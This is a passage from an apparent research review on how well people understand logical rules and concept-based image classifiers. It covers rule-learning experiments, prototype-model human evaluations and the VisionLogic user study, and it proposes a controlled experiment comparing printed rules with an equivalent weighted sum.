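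A better test uses people's answers to individual objects. Piantadosi and colleagues built a simulated learner that looks for short rules made from a fixed set of logical operations. If "implies" is a basic operation in human thought, adding it to the set should help predict people's mistakes. The scores below are log-likelihoods for answers to new sequences of objects, and they cover only the concepts that need no more than Boolean logic. Scores closer to zero are better.

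| Operations available to the simulated learner | Score |
|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | −16,427 |
| AND, OR, NOT, "implies" | −16,441 |
| AND, OR, NOT, "if and only if" | −16,305 |
| all five | −16,297 |
| AND, OR, NOT, with every rule in DNF | −16,344 |

Adding "implies" to AND, OR and NOT made the predictions slightly worse. In the version with all five operations, the fitted learner gave "implies" a prior probability of only about 0.001, although 10 to 15 more objects could outweigh that prior. The DNF learner did about as well as the best one, and the experiment could not separate the top four. These results mildly support rules in the toy classifier's format.

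In these experiments, "implies" is part of a concept's definition, as in "an object is wudsy if being blue implies being a circle", which resembles an implication gate in LogicCBM. In a decision rule, the implication instead runs from the conditions to the concept. Someone who learns that wudsy means "circle AND blue" has learned the rule "circle AND blue implies wudsy", so the results for AND apply to the conditions of decision rules. A component implication restricts which combinations can occur, and none of the 108 concepts tests how well people use such a fact.

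A reanalysis from August 2026 suggests that people rely on simpler rules than the simulated learner does. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a learner of this kind, then trained it further on people's answers. Over all 108 concepts, the network scored −69,424 on new sequences, better than the −79,023 of the best original learner. A network trained only on people's answers scored −106,926, so starting from the logical learner improved the score.

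After the second stage of training, the hypotheses that best matched the network's answers used 2.2 fewer operations on average. When wudsy meant "the largest blue object", some people also accepted a blue object that was not the largest. If readers of printed rules drop conditions in the same way, they may remember Rule 1 as "yellow bill AND striped wing" and forget the red crown. The improvement in score was measured across all the concepts together, so it isn't evidence about "implies" in particular.

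A good fit also doesn't show that people think in logical operations. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the same task to large language models, which have no built-in AND or OR. These models predicted human behavior at least as well as the simulated learners did, but made different predictions about which rules people had inferred.

### Reading printed rules

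Two older studies gave people the rules themselves. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared unordered rule sets with ordered decision lists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about a model's decisions and wrote descriptions of its classes. They were faster and more accurate with the unordered sets. But the method that produced those sets also favored short rules with little overlap, so the lack of order may not explain the whole difference.

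In 2019, Lage and colleagues varied several kinds of complexity separately and found that newly defined intermediate concepts slowed people down more than extra length or repeated terms did. Shortening a model by naming its parts may therefore make it slower to use. For example, a builder could define "A-type bill" as "hooked bill OR (yellow bill AND NOT red crown)" and reduce the bird classifier to "A-type bill AND striped wing", but readers would then have to keep the definition in mind.

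Both studies used features with clear meanings, so participants never had to judge whether a learned detector had found what its name suggested.

### When people disagree with the model about what it sees

That judgment is unavoidable in models built on prototypical parts. HIVE, from 2022, was an early set of human tests for such models and covered ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. According to Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, the HIVE team found that people could understand ProtoTree's tree structure. Davoodi and colleagues criticize HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the scores that the models use to weigh their prototypes.

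In the paper's own experiments, crowdworkers judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the object (1,304 pairs of prototypes) and whether the region the model matched to it showed the same thing (1,984 pairs of matches). TesNet, in the last row, is a variant of ProtoPNet that pushes a class's prototypes further apart.

| Model | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found similar |
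|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |

People accepted nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches. Even someone who understands the tree perfectly could follow the wrong branch when applying it by eye, because the model counts a prototype as present where a person sees no resemblance.

Another experiment tested simulation by showing participants the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image, with their scores, and asking them to guess which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 85.4% for SPARROW, another variant. These figures make the models look easier to read than they are, because each prototype was shown with its class number, so participants could get the answer by comparing numbers without understanding the images.

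Davoodi and colleagues also used only images where the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. For a model called ProtoPool, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions on bird photographs, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%. People may therefore find a set of ten prototypes easy to use even when it doesn't represent the model.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can recognize components that a model has discovered by itself. The 72 participants each answered 18 questions, which asked them to pick the image that best represented a concept, find the image that didn't belong among images of one concept, or name a set of images. The paper reports that people found its model's concepts more intuitive than those of competing models. Tests like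 these are useful before anyone reads a rule, because people can't apply a rule if they can't recognize its components.

### VisionLogic's study with 465 participants

The larger recent study evaluated VisionLogic, which finds image regions where blurring switches a feature off. Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people and kept the 465 who passed the screening. Participants learned to predict a classifier's answers for one of three pairs of animals. Each pair represented a different use of an explanation: finding a bias (husky or wolf), finding a strategy that isn't obvious (otter or beaver), and understanding the model's failures (kit fox or red fox).

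Each participant saw at most one kind of explanation. One group received none, and a control group received saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The others received boxes around image regions found by VisionLogic or by one of two earlier methods for discovering visual concepts, ACE and CRAFT. In three sessions, participants studied 5, 10 and then 15 images with the model's answers. After each session, they predicted the model's answers for seven more images without explanations.

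Average accuracy over the three sessions was as follows:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| saliency map | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic's group did significantly better than each of the other four groups, with corrected p-values of 0.03 or less, and reached 90% by the second session. For otters and beavers, it did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups, but Geng and colleagues report no significant advantage over the group that had no explanation. The no-explanation group was already at 89%, which left little room for improvement.

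None of the explanations helped people with the two foxes. The group that saw no explanation had the highest average, and the VisionLogic group came second but did not do significantly better than any other group. An earlier study of CRAFT had the same problem with this pair. One possible reason is that a box shows where a feature is but not how the model combines it with others, and the combination may matter most when the model makes mistakes.

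The groups were also rather small, with 18 to 45 people each. In the husky study, scores had standard deviations of 17 to 24 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points, and correcting for multiple comparisons would lower that chance. If scores in the fox study varied by a similar amount, it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

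All these scores measure simulation, meaning how well participants predict the model's answers. Geng and colleagues describe the husky task as bias detection, but a person can predict a biased model's answers well without recognizing the bias as a fault. Participants saw boxes rather than thresholds or rules, so the study is good evidence for one way of displaying components but doesn't test whether people benefit from AND or implications.

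### A comparison that changes only the logic

Comparing a trained rule model with a trained concept bottleneck would not settle the question either, because the two would probably differ in their detectors, accuracy and explanation length, any of which could affect the result. To isolate the effect of the logic, a study has to keep the components, predictions and display the same.

The bird example makes this possible, because one weighted sum matches the two rules on every combination of components. Half of the participants would see the rules. The other half would see this version:

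- Add 3 points for a striped wing, 2 for a hooked bill and 1 for a yellow bill. Subtract 1 for a red crown.
- Predict species A if the total is at least 3.5.

The rules and the weighted sum are equally accurate by construction. They are also similar in length, since the rules contain five literals and the sum contains four weights and a threshold.

The study would also vary the facts about how the components are related. Each participant would see one of three versions:

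| Version | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| implication | If the bill is yellow, it is visible. If the bill is hooked, it is visible. |
| conjunction | The bill is never both yellow and hidden. The bill is never both hooked and hidden. |
| filler | two true sentences of similar length that don't relate the components |

The first two versions are logically equivalent, so a difference in their results would show the effect of form alone. Comparing either one with the filler would show whether the information helps. Crossing the three versions with the two models gives six groups.

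When the components have bird names, people already know that a yellow bill in a photograph must be visible. People in the filler group could therefore supply the missing implication themselves, which would hide its benefit. The researchers should repeat the study with letters in place of the component names, so that participants know that K implies M only if someone tells them.

For the simulation task, participants would get lists of component values instead of photographs, which prevents the disagreements about similarity that Davoodi and colleagues found. If the test used all 20 possible combinations, someone who always answered "not A" would score 75%, because the model predicts species A for only 5 of them. A better test uses those five and five near misses, such as photographs 2 and 4, so that the same strategy scores 50%. The study would measure accuracy and response time.

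Testing whether participants can spot errors requires two kinds of question. In the first, participants see several lists of component values and mark each list whose values can't all be correct, such as one that includes both a yellow bill and no visible bill. The score has to count false alarms as well as detected errors, since a participant who marked every list would catch all the errors. In the second, participants decide whether the model can ever assign a bird with a red crown to species A. The rules and the weighted sum each contain enough information to answer this.

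Descriptions are harder to score. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to describe what "wudsy" meant, but many answers were too ambiguous to analyze. People wrote "tallest" whether or not ties counted. One solution is to give each description to a second person who has never seen the model, and score it by how accurately that person classifies the same ten birds.

The required number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For a 10-point difference in accuracy, a standard deviation of 20 points and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each side of a comparison needs about

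2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.10² ≈ 63 people.

Six groups of 32 people, 192 in total, would give 64 people for each version of the facts and 96 for each model. The second run with letters would need another 192. Testing whether implications help readers of the rules 10 points more than readers of the sum would take about four times as many people, because it compares two differences.

The researchers should also recruit people who resemble the model's intended users. Lake and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on rule learning in which participants aged 18 to 21 were right 78.6% of the time and those aged 60 to 87 were right 65.9% of the time. That difference is larger than the one the researchers are looking for in this study.

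Two rules may be too few to reveal a difference, so a follow-up should use longer rule sets. However, some rule sets, such as Towell and Shavlik's example, have no equivalent single weighted sum, so the researchers would have to choose longer ones that do.
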